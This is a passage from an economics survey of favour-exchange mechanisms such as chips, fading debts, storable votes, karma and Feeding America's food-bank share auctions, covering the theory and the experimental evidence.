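They could instead agree to help whenever they can, and to accept a risk that the relationship ends after any round without a favour. To stop Alice from hiding a free evening, her expected loss from this risk must be at least 1 unit. But half of all rounds pass without a favour even when both are honest, so each loses an average of 0.5 a round, as much as they gain from the favours. If each were free 40% of the time, only a fifth of rounds would pass without a favour. Each would then gain 0.8 a round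 from favours and lose 0.2 to the risk, provided they were patient enough for the threat to matter. That leaves 0.6 each, compared with an average of 0.4 each with a single chip. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell describe joint punishments as having a "feast-or-famine" character for this reason.

### Longer accounts

With more chips, one person can do several favours before the other does any. Markus Möbius introduced this kind of favour counting in 2001, in a model where chances to help arrive at random moments. Each person's willingness to help depends on the difference between the numbers of favours the two have done. Later descriptions differ on what happens when this difference reaches its limit. Olszewski and Safronov (2018) write in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* that cooperation breaks down, while Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell describe a pause until the debtor repays.

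In Olszewski and Safronov's own version, a person who does a favour receives a chip, and a person who already holds all the chips stops helping until the other has earned one back. Alice and Bob are free equally often, so chips move in each direction at the same rate, and in the long run every division of the chips is equally common. With m chips there are m + 1 possible divisions. Opportunities are wasted only in the two divisions where one person holds all the chips. In those divisions, only that person's opportunities to help are wasted, which are half of all opportunities. The wasted share is therefore half of 2/(m + 1), or 1/(m + 1).

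| Chips in total | Share of opportunities wasted | Smallest δ at which both keep helping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.667 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.877 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.962 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.993 |

Players must be more patient when there are more chips, because an extra chip may make no difference for a long time. When it does, either Alice gets a favour worth 3 when she would otherwise have had no chips left, or she already holds every chip and can skip a favour that would have lowered her payoff by 1. Suppose there are four chips and Alice has three. Without discounting, the fourth has a 1/5 chance of gaining her 3 and a 4/5 chance of saving her 1, so it is worth 1.4, compared with 2.6 for her first chip.

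Any chip is therefore worth more than the favour that earns it, as long as discounting doesn't reduce its value too much. Olszewski and Safronov use this to prove that chips approach efficiency. They first choose enough chips to make the waste as small as they like, then show that with that many chips everyone keeps helping once δ is close enough to 1.

At δ = 0.99, Alice and Bob can use eight chips and waste 11% of their opportunities, while at δ = 0.9999 they can use 87 chips and waste 1.1%. Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, proves that the loss is of order √(1 − δ) and can't shrink faster in any equilibrium where people base their decisions on the public history and what they currently know. A planner who can commit faces the same limit when agents have a finite list of values without the necessary ties. Kawahara also proves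 that favour exchange never reaches the first best exactly while δ is below 1.

One-for-one chips work less well when people differ. Suppose Alice is able to do a favour in 30% of rounds and Bob in 15%. Alice must receive a favour for each one she does, so she can use at most half of her opportunities. Olszewski and Safronov solve this by giving a chip only with some probability. If each of Alice's favours earned her a chip half the time, she could do two favours for every one of Bob's. She would still benefit, because she would lose 2 units for every 3 she gained.

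Chips also work less well when opportunities come in more than two kinds. In one of Olszewski and Safronov's examples, players using one-for-one chips do no better than players who ignore the past, and even awarding chips at random does not achieve efficiency. With three or more people, someone also has to decide who owes a chip for a favour that benefits several of them. Olszewski and Safronov propose a more complicated scheme, in which the chance of earning a chip depends on how much an action helps or hurts the other players. This scheme approaches efficiency in many of these cases.

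### Debts that fade

Chip systems give every favour the same weight, however unequal the balance has become. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008) let the exchange rate vary with the balance and let claims grow or shrink in periods without favours. In the best equilibria, the relative price of a favour falls as a person's entitlement grows, and the person who is behind becomes better off while no favours are done, which they call *forgiveness*. They find that the two changes raise payoffs considerably. According to Guo and Hörner, Hauser and Hopenhayn's calculations show that the chip rule can lose up to 30% of the surplus.

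Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell work out a rule with fading debts for people who can do part of a favour, such as covering half a shift. The debtor begins by offering a full favour. The creditor also offers a fraction of one, equal to (δ − δ*)/(δ + δ*), where δ* is the smallest discount factor at which a single chip works. After each round without a favour, the gap between the two offers shrinks by a factor of δ*/δ. With Alice and Bob's numbers and δ = 0.8, the offers are:

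| Rounds without a favour since the debt arose | Debtor's offer | Creditor's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Fading debts give the creditor a reason to help. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell imagine the debtor saying, "Yeah, but what have you done for me lately?" If Bob owes Alice and she hides that she has a free evening, no favour is done that round and his debt shrinks.

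At δ = 0.8, Alice and Bob aren't patient enough for two chips, but the fading rule lets them use 55% of their opportunities, compared with 50% for a single chip. Because the two offers always add up to the same amount, they never use more than 60% under the fading rule, even as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.9, they use 57% under this rule and 67% with two chips.

People who have just met can sometimes do better by starting with a *honeymoon*. Nobody owes anything yet, so both offer full favours in the first round. If one helps, the other becomes the debtor and the fading rule begins. If neither helps, the relationship may end, and this risk discourages them from hiding an opportunity to help.

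Guo and Hörner's planner could end up excluding an agent when both sides would prefer to start again. Hauser and Hopenhayn show that people trading favours can avoid this, because the best equilibria never reach a point where both people would gain by switching to another equilibrium. In their model, chances to help arrive in continuous time. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell find that the best equilibria can reach such a point when time is divided into rounds and people can't return a favour immediately.

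### What the folk theorem guarantees

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin had already proved in 1994 that patient people can cooperate almost perfectly in games like this one. Their folk theorem covers players who can't see each other's actions but all see a public signal that depends on them. Over time, it must be possible to tell from the signal which player has changed their behaviour. The theorem applies to any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than they would get in an equilibrium of a single round. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium of the repeated game comes as close to those payoffs as we like.

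The theorem also covers private information if we treat a whole plan, such as "help whenever I am free", as one action. Kawahara notes that favour exchange meets the condition on signals:

| Behaviour | Alice does a favour | Bob does a favour | No favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help when free | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Alice secretly stops | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Bob secretly stops | 25% | 0% | 75% |

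The share of rounds without a favour rises by the same amount whether Alice or Bob stops doing favours, so from that figure alone they could justify only joint punishments. The first two columns show which of them has stopped, so they can punish that person by moving future utility to the other instead of destroying it.

The theorem doesn't give Alice and Bob a rule to follow, show how quickly the waste disappears, or imply that they will cooperate. Some equilibria give each of them close to 0.5 a round, but others give Alice 0.1 and Bob 0.6, or both of them 0.01. Never helping is also an equilibrium at every δ. Chip strategies partly address these limitations by describing behaviour that people could follow.

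### Firms that trade market share

Colluding firms can use the same kind of favours to keep prices high. Suppose two firms sell to a buyer who will pay up to 10 for one unit each period. Each firm's cost is 7 or 9 with equal probability, and only that firm knows it. The firms would like to charge 10 and have the lower-cost firm make the sale, but a high-cost firm would then claim a low cost. Payments between the firms could keep them honest but might leave evidence for the authorities.

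A sale is worth 3 to a low-cost firm and 1 to a high-cost one, so the firms can use the priority rule from the telescope example, with the firm that has priority making the sale when costs are equal. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell explain that such "future market share favors" underlie Athey and Bagwell's 2001 result that colluding firms can reach their first best.

The firms earn a total of 2.5 a period on average. If they competed, they would earn 1, and the average price would fall from 10 to 8.5. They must also resist openly undercutting each other. A low-cost firm without priority could charge slightly less than 10 and earn almost 3 when it was supposed to sell nothing. If undercutting would end collusion permanently, the firms need a δ of about 0.83 to prevent it, rather than the 2/3 that is enough for honest reports.

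Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, consider firms whose punishments must fall on all of them equally, which rules out favours. In the example, the firms could stay honest by starting a price war that costs each of them 1 unit whenever both claim low costs. Both do so a quarter of the time, so the wars cost a total of 0.5 per period. This cancels the 0.5 gained by giving each sale to the lower-cost firm, so the firms would do just as well by charging 10 and splitting the market whatever their costs.

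Bidders who meet at a series of auctions can also take turns winning. In Olszewski and Safronov's example, two bidders use chips to decide who wins each object. This lets them keep prices low, and the object usually goes to the bidder who values it more. Their result still holds when the bidders' information is related, a case that earlier constructions didn't fully cover.

### A principal who can't commit

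An employer who approves or rejects each of an employee's projects can also reward honesty with future approvals. But if the employer cannot commit to those approvals, it will keep a promise only when breaking it would leave it worse off. Economists call such an arrangement *relational* because it depends on what both sides expect from the rest of the relationship.

In Guo and Hörner's numerical example, a unit is worth 0.52 to the agent on average. If a unit costs 0.55 to supply, a principal who supplies every unit loses 0.03 a round. A principal who can commit may still promise this to an agent who has passed up enough units, but one who can't commit would stop supplying, so the agent wouldn't believe the promise. If the cost is 0.5, the agent wouldn't believe a threat of permanent exclusion, because the principal earns 0.02 a round by supplying every unit and nothing by excluding the agent.

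Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos study a principal who repeatedly decides whether to delegate a project and can't commit to future decisions. In Guo and Hörner's description of the result, the principal gives away projects when the agent's expected future utility is high enough, but eventually stops delegating for good. This resembles the case with a cost of 0.55. The principal can't keep approving everything for ever, so an agent with a high balance must eventually spend some of it. An agent whose balance reaches zero can't rebuild it.

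In Li, Matouschek and Powell's model, the prospect of more power later encourages the agent to use its present power well. The agent's power can end up either restricted or entrenched.

### Partners who can leave

A person who owes a favour may prefer to leave. Suppose Alice and Bob use a single chip and δ is 0.8. The chip holder expects an average of 0.42 a round and the debtor only 0.08. If each could get 0.1 a round by leaving, the debtor would leave as soon as they had received a favour, so neither would do the first favour. To sustain the exchange, they would need a δ of at least 0.82, compared with 0.67 without that option, because greater patience brings the debtor's prospects closer to the creditor's. Access to an ordinary market can also make the exchange harder to sustain, since someone who cheats a partner can still buy what they need from strangers.

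In *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, Caro Burnett and Carrasco study two partners who must repeatedly agree on a joint action, such as how much to spend on advertising. Each privately learns which amount it prefers that month. A partner with an unusually strong wish to spend more or less gets more influence over the current decision and gives up influence over later ones. But if either can leave at any time, a partner whose promised utility has fallen to the value of leaving has no future influence left to give up, so it gets less say in the current decision than it would if it had to stay.

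Caro Burnett and Carrasco conclude that the partners' total utility stays a fixed distance below the first best, however patient they are. That seems too strong as a general rule. With ten chips and δ = 0.999, Alice would expect about 0.44 a round even with no chips left, so neither she nor Bob would leave for 0.4. The first best is 0.5, and adding more chips as δ rises would bring them closer to it. The folk theorem supports this, since patient players can adjust each other's promised utility in steps small enough to keep it above any exit value that is clearly below the first best. The option to leave does more harm when the partners are impatient or when leaving is worth almost as much as staying.

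Outside options also change how a partnership develops. Carrasco and William Fuchs had shown that if neither partner can leave, the best arrangement eventually lets one of them make every decision. When both can leave, neither partner's promised utility can fall far enough for that to happen. Influence keeps shifting between them, and in the long run it doesn't matter who had more at the start. If only one partner can leave, that partner gains influence on average until they make every decision, because only the other partner's promised utility can fall to its lowest possible level.

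## Evidence from experiments and working systems

Most of the theory assumes that agents can work out what a saved vote, a credit or a favour will be worth to them later. People who can't might do no better under these mechanisms than by taking turns. Laboratory experiments and a few working systems give some idea of how much of the predicted gain real people achieve.

### Votes that people can save

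The economist Alessandra Casella proposed *storable votes*, the idea that started Jackson and Sonnenschein on their linking mechanism. Each member of a committee gets a limited number of votes to use across a series of yes-or-no decisions. The side that casts more votes wins each decision, so members can save their votes for the decisions they care about most. Casella had in mind the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which met monthly to decide whether to change interest rates.

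Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested the idea on 182 students at two Californian universities. Groups of two, three or six students voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote per proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer drew each student's value for a proposal at random between −100 and 100, and students earned the size of that value if the vote went their way. Nearly all students played 30 series, with new partners each time.

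The best strategy is easiest to see when two voters disagree about two proposals. Whoever spends more bonus votes on the first proposal wins it, but has fewer left for the second and loses that one. Each bonus vote therefore only moves some chance of winning from one proposal to the other. Voters don't yet know their value for the second proposal, but its expected size is about 50. Whatever the other voter does, the best strategy is to spend both bonus votes on the first proposal if it matters more than 50, and save both if it matters less.

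If both voters follow this strategy, the first decision achieves three-quarters of the possible gain over tossing a coin whenever they disagree. The second achieves none of it, because both voters use up their remaining votes when there is no later decision to save them for. The average is about 37%. Ordinary voting gains nothing, since any disagreement between two people with one vote each ends in a tie.

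The table gives the predicted share of the possible gain, along with the difference that storable votes made in the experiment:

| Voters | Ordinary voting | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals | Average difference in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 37% | 53% | +38 points |
| 3 | 86% | 80–86%, depending on the equilibrium | 81% | −3 points |
| 6 | 81% | 87% | 86% | +4 points |

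With three voters, storable votes can lead to worse outcomes than ordinary voting. Ordinary voting never ties in a group of three, but under storable votes a member who has saved votes may outvote the other two on the last proposal without caring much about it. The theory predicted this loss, and it occurred in the experiment. Overall, the students achieved 93% of the gain over ordinary voting that storable votes made possible.

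The students did not play the equilibrium strategy. With two voters and two proposals, that strategy never splits the bonus votes, but most students did. The typical student cast one vote if the proposal's importance to them was below about 37, two if it was between 37 and 62, and three if it was higher. Students used similar cut-offs in groups of three and six, although the best strategy differs, and changed them only slightly with practice.

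Students did cast more votes when they cared more. In every session with two proposals, more than half of them broke this pattern in fewer than a tenth of their decisions. Casella and colleagues calculate that the exact cut-offs matter little as long as voters follow the pattern. Splitting votes can even help when both voters do it, because the best joint plan for two voters has cut-offs of 33 and 66. Casting votes at random would have lowered payoffs in every treatment.

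The students couldn't vote against the side they preferred, so the experiment tested only whether they would reveal how strongly they felt. The comparison with ordinary voting also uses results calculated from the same values rather than votes by a second group of students.

### Budgets for strong reports

Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm tested a version of the linking mechanism in 2012. Each subject's preference was equally likely to be strong or weak. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) describes the budget as 20 tokens to spend over 40 periods, so a subject could claim a strong preference exactly as often as one was expected to occur. Subjects who met new partners each time overwhelmingly exaggerated when they had no budget, but captured nearly all of the possible gain when they had one.

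Engelmann and Grimm also let the same subjects meet repeatedly without a budget, which of these experiments is the most similar to an exchange of favours. Subjects could reward a partner's honesty only by being honest in return. Repeated meetings made reports significantly more truthful, and outcomes more efficient, only when subjects could choose their partners.

The quota worked well in this experiment partly because the experimenters had chosen the odds and could set the quota correctly. The result supports the theory's claim about incentives, but it doesn't show what happens when a planner misjudges the population.

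In a 2010 experiment by Rafael Hortala-Vallve and Aniol Llorente-Saguer, two people with opposed preferences divided a fixed number of votes among several issues at once. Honest voting, in which people allot votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue, isn't generally an equilibrium of this game. As subjects gained experience, they voted honestly less often and played the equilibrium more often. They came close to the predicted welfare even when their behaviour was far from equilibrium. Like Casella's students, they did well without being fully truthful or fully strategic.

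### Bidding karma against strangers

Elokda and colleagues tested a karma economy with 400 people in groups of 20. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone started with 9 units of karma and could hold at most 18. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired people at random, privately showed them how urgent their need was, and gave them ten seconds to bid. The higher bidder scored points equal to their urgency and gave up the karma they had bid, which the system shared out among the group.

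In two of the four treatments, half of all needs were urgent and worth 5 points. In the other two, a quarter were urgent and worth 9 points. All other needs were worth 1 point. In one treatment of each pair, people could bid any whole number up to their balance, and in the other they could bid only half their balance or nothing.

The benchmark was random allocation, which the researchers calculated from the urgencies that people actually drew. Always serving the more urgent person would improve on it by a third in the first pair of treatments and by a half in the second. In theory, far-sighted bidders achieve almost all of that. The actual gains, averaged over five groups in each treatment, were much smaller:

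| Urgent needs | Possible gain | Gain with two possible bids | Gain with free bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of rounds, worth 5 | 33% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| A quarter of rounds, worth 9 | 50% | 10.7% | 8.3% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random allocation, but the average group captured only about 15% to 21% of the possible gain. People departed from the theoretical strategy mainly by bidding too much when their need was not urgent. Across all treatments, the median bid was 4 for an urgent need and 3 for any other. But overbidding doesn't fully explain the shortfall, and its effect on people's scores was unclear. Bidding too little for urgent needs did lower scores, and most of the people who did worse than random allocation had underbid in this way. The lowest scorers bid about the same whether or not their need was urgent, while the highest scorers stayed close to the theoretical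 strategy. People whose bids differed from the theoretical ones by an average of about one unit or less achieved nearly the full gain, and those whose bids differed by two units achieved roughly half of it.

The gains were also uneven. People with scores in the upper half improved on random allocation by an average of 24% to 32%, depending on the treatment, while those in the lower half did about as well as the lower half would have done with random allocation. The bottom tenth did worse. Their median score was 52% below what random allocation would have given them on average, whereas bad luck alone would have left them about 34% below. Many of them were among the 23 people who had stopped playing, for whom the system bid nothing. When the people who had stopped playing are excluded, the bottom tenth did no worse than under random allocation.

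Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants benefited from karma. To get this figure, they ranked people by how well they did and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation. Nobody played under both rules, so the figure doesn't show that nine out of ten individuals would have preferred karma. The researchers had registered a different test of fairness in advance, based on the spread of people's earnings, but dropped it because it can favour a scheme that leaves everyone worse off.

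They had also expected free bidding to be more efficient than a choice between two bids, but found no significant difference. The simpler scheme may therefore be good enough when needs are either urgent or not, though it would probably lose more efficiency if urgency had several levels.

The theory assumes that people are far-sighted and that the distribution of karma settles down. The distributions became about as steady as predicted within five rounds, but only some participants were far-sighted. Training may matter a great deal. In a separate session with free bidding and frequent urgent needs, the median gain was 37% across 28 observations from graduate students in a game theory class, compared with 13% for the online participants. Elokda and colleagues regard the online results as a lower bound. That seems reasonable for people who would use such a system daily, but few of them would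 have studied game theory.

The researchers also simulated quotas that allowed people about half or twice as many urgent reports as they needed. These quotas still achieved around half of the possible gain, more than the real bidders achieved with karma. But the simulated people made no mistakes and reported as truthfully as the quota allowed, so the comparison can't show which scheme would work better in practice.

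### A currency that ran short

The babysitting co-operative in the theory of scrip has a real counterpart on Capitol Hill in Washington, which Joan and Richard Sweeney described in 1977. About 150 families paid one another in scrip for babysitting. At one point too little scrip was in circulation. Families wanted to build up a reserve before going out, so few went out and there were few chances to babysit. The co-op first tried requiring members to go out. Issuing more scrip worked much better, until the co-op issued too much and sitters became hard to find.

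Both failures are consistent with what the theory predicts about the number of coupons. But in the simplest models, a family with a coupon spends it whenever it wants an evening out. The Capitol Hill families saved scrip they could have spent, so trade slowed before anyone needed to run out. The evidence only compares one co-op with itself over time, but new scrip revived trade without any change in how much members wanted to go out, which suggests that the amount of scrip mattered.

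### Auctions for donated food

Feeding America, a US charity, runs the largest well-documented system of this kind. It passes surplus food from manufacturers and distributors to about 210 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how the charity replaced a queue with auctions in 2005.

Under the queue, Feeding America compared the food each food bank had received with its *Goal Factor*, a measure based on the number of poor people in its area. It offered the next truckload to the food bank that was furthest behind, which had four to six hours to accept. If the food bank refused, the load still counted as food it had received. Only about ten food banks could consider a load before it had to go back to the donor.

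The queue worked as designed, since a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received about 1% more food. But it treated every pound of food alike. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks received and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and University of Chicago academics, including Canice Prendergast, spent more than a year working on a replacement. Feeding America didn't want food banks to pay with money, because those in richer areas could raise more. Some directors distrusted markets altogether, including John Arnold, who told Prendergast that he ran a food bank because he was a socialist.

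The committee chose an artificial currency called *shares*, which food banks can spend only on food and other goods in the system. Each food bank's initial budget was proportional to its Goal Factor. Twice every weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Prendergast had argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, as Vickrey proposed, but others thought it clearer for winners to pay their own bids.

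At midnight, the system returns the shares spent that day to the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. If food banks spend 10,000 shares, a food bank with 1% of the total Goal Factor gets 100, whether or not it has won anything. Over longer periods, Feeding America increases the number of shares in line with the amount of food. This is meant to keep prices steady and help food banks judge how much to bid, and it guards against a shortage of shares like the currency shortage the babysitters had.

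Some food is more trouble to collect than it is worth, so food banks can bid as low as −2,000 shares. When the winning bid is negative, the winner receives shares for taking the load. Food banks can also auction food they obtained elsewhere and keep the shares from the sale.

The directors worried most about small food banks, and several rules protect them:

- Bids are sealed, and every load is listed at least two hours before bidding closes, so a large food bank gains nothing by having someone watch for a last-minute chance to outbid the rest.
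- Food banks with a Goal Factor below the median can borrow shares without interest. They repay the loan with at least half of the shares they receive each night.
- Food banks that can't use a whole truckload can bid jointly and split it.
- A food bank could let a Feeding America employee bid for it, or ask a committee of directors for extra shares.

Small food banks made good use of credit, which contributed to about 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011. Joint bids made up less than 2% of winning bids, though a few food banks relied on them heavily. Food banks handed over their bidding only when a director was on holiday. By 2017, nobody had appealed to the committee.

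### What the auctions changed

The auctions revealed differences in value that had not affected allocation under the queue. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had so much produce from other donors that more of it was worth almost nothing to them.

Food banks with good local donors bought small amounts of expensive food and often left shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Food banks with few donors mostly bought cheap food in bulk. They received 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than an even division would have given them. Arnold's food bank also bought mostly cheaper food, and he became one of the system's strongest supporters.

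Prendergast (2022) estimates in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that redistributing the food in this way raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved about $16 million a year by choosing food from closer to home. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the model, since nobody can observe what a load is worth to a food bank or what the food bank already has in stock. In a 2016 draft of the same study, Prendergast estimated the gain at almost another pound of food for every pound allocated. Elokda and colleagues object that Prendergast's model makes strong simplifying assumptions about strategy and doesn't capture how food banks ration their shares over time.

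Altmann's *Choice by Design* addresses that objection with a model in which food banks plan ahead. It uses winning and losing bids from 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 to infer what 165 food banks needed and how full their warehouses were. It then simulates what would have happened under the old queue. Under the queue, the 320 tons of food available each day would have been worth only as much as 215 tons allocated by auction. On average, 88% of food banks are better off with the auctions. Those likely to be worse off tend to have below-average Goal Factors, and appear to have done well under the queue by accepting whatever others refused.

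The queue does badly in these simulations partly because food banks don't know when the next offer will come. They are about three times as likely to accept a given load as they are under the auctions, even if another food bank needs it more. Altmann separates the gain into three steps:

| Change from the old queue | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| Offer each load to every food bank in turn, instead of about ten | 16% |
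| Auction each load as it arrives | 36% |
| Auction the day's loads together | 48% |

The last step helps because a food bank that can see all the day's loads won't fill its warehouse with the first acceptable one. The estimates for the second and third steps are imprecise, so their order could be reversed. Still, the result suggests that charities unwilling to hold auctions could benefit from offering food in batches.

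The supply of food also rose, though it is harder to tell how much of the increase the auctions caused. Prendergast reports that donations grew by more than 100 million pounds a year, from a little over 200 million. In the first seven months, supply rose by 50 million pounds on a base of about 140 million. The auctions could plausibly have contributed, because they let Feeding America place food faster and accept loads it would once have turned down. But no comparison group of food banks kept the queue, and Hurricane Katrina, which struck two months after the auctions began, may have prompted extra donations. The auctions' clearest direct contribution was the roughly 12 million pounds of food a year that food banks offered to one another.

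Prendergast gives two reasons why an artificial currency suited this setting. Food banks expect to take part indefinitely, and more than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that misses out today can expect another chance soon. These conditions match the theory's assumption of patient agents. But a food bank's needs are related from one day to the next, whereas most of the models assume they are independent. After winning a type of food, a food bank is 35% less likely to bid for the same type over the following days, and Altmann attributes 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in stocks. Guarantees against hostile rivals therefore don't directly apply when they rely on independent values.

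Food banks may have little need for those guarantees. Altmann considers collusion highly unlikely because it would harm other food banks, and most managers care about the people those food banks serve. The auctions' success is therefore weaker evidence about how shares would work among claimants who cared only about themselves.
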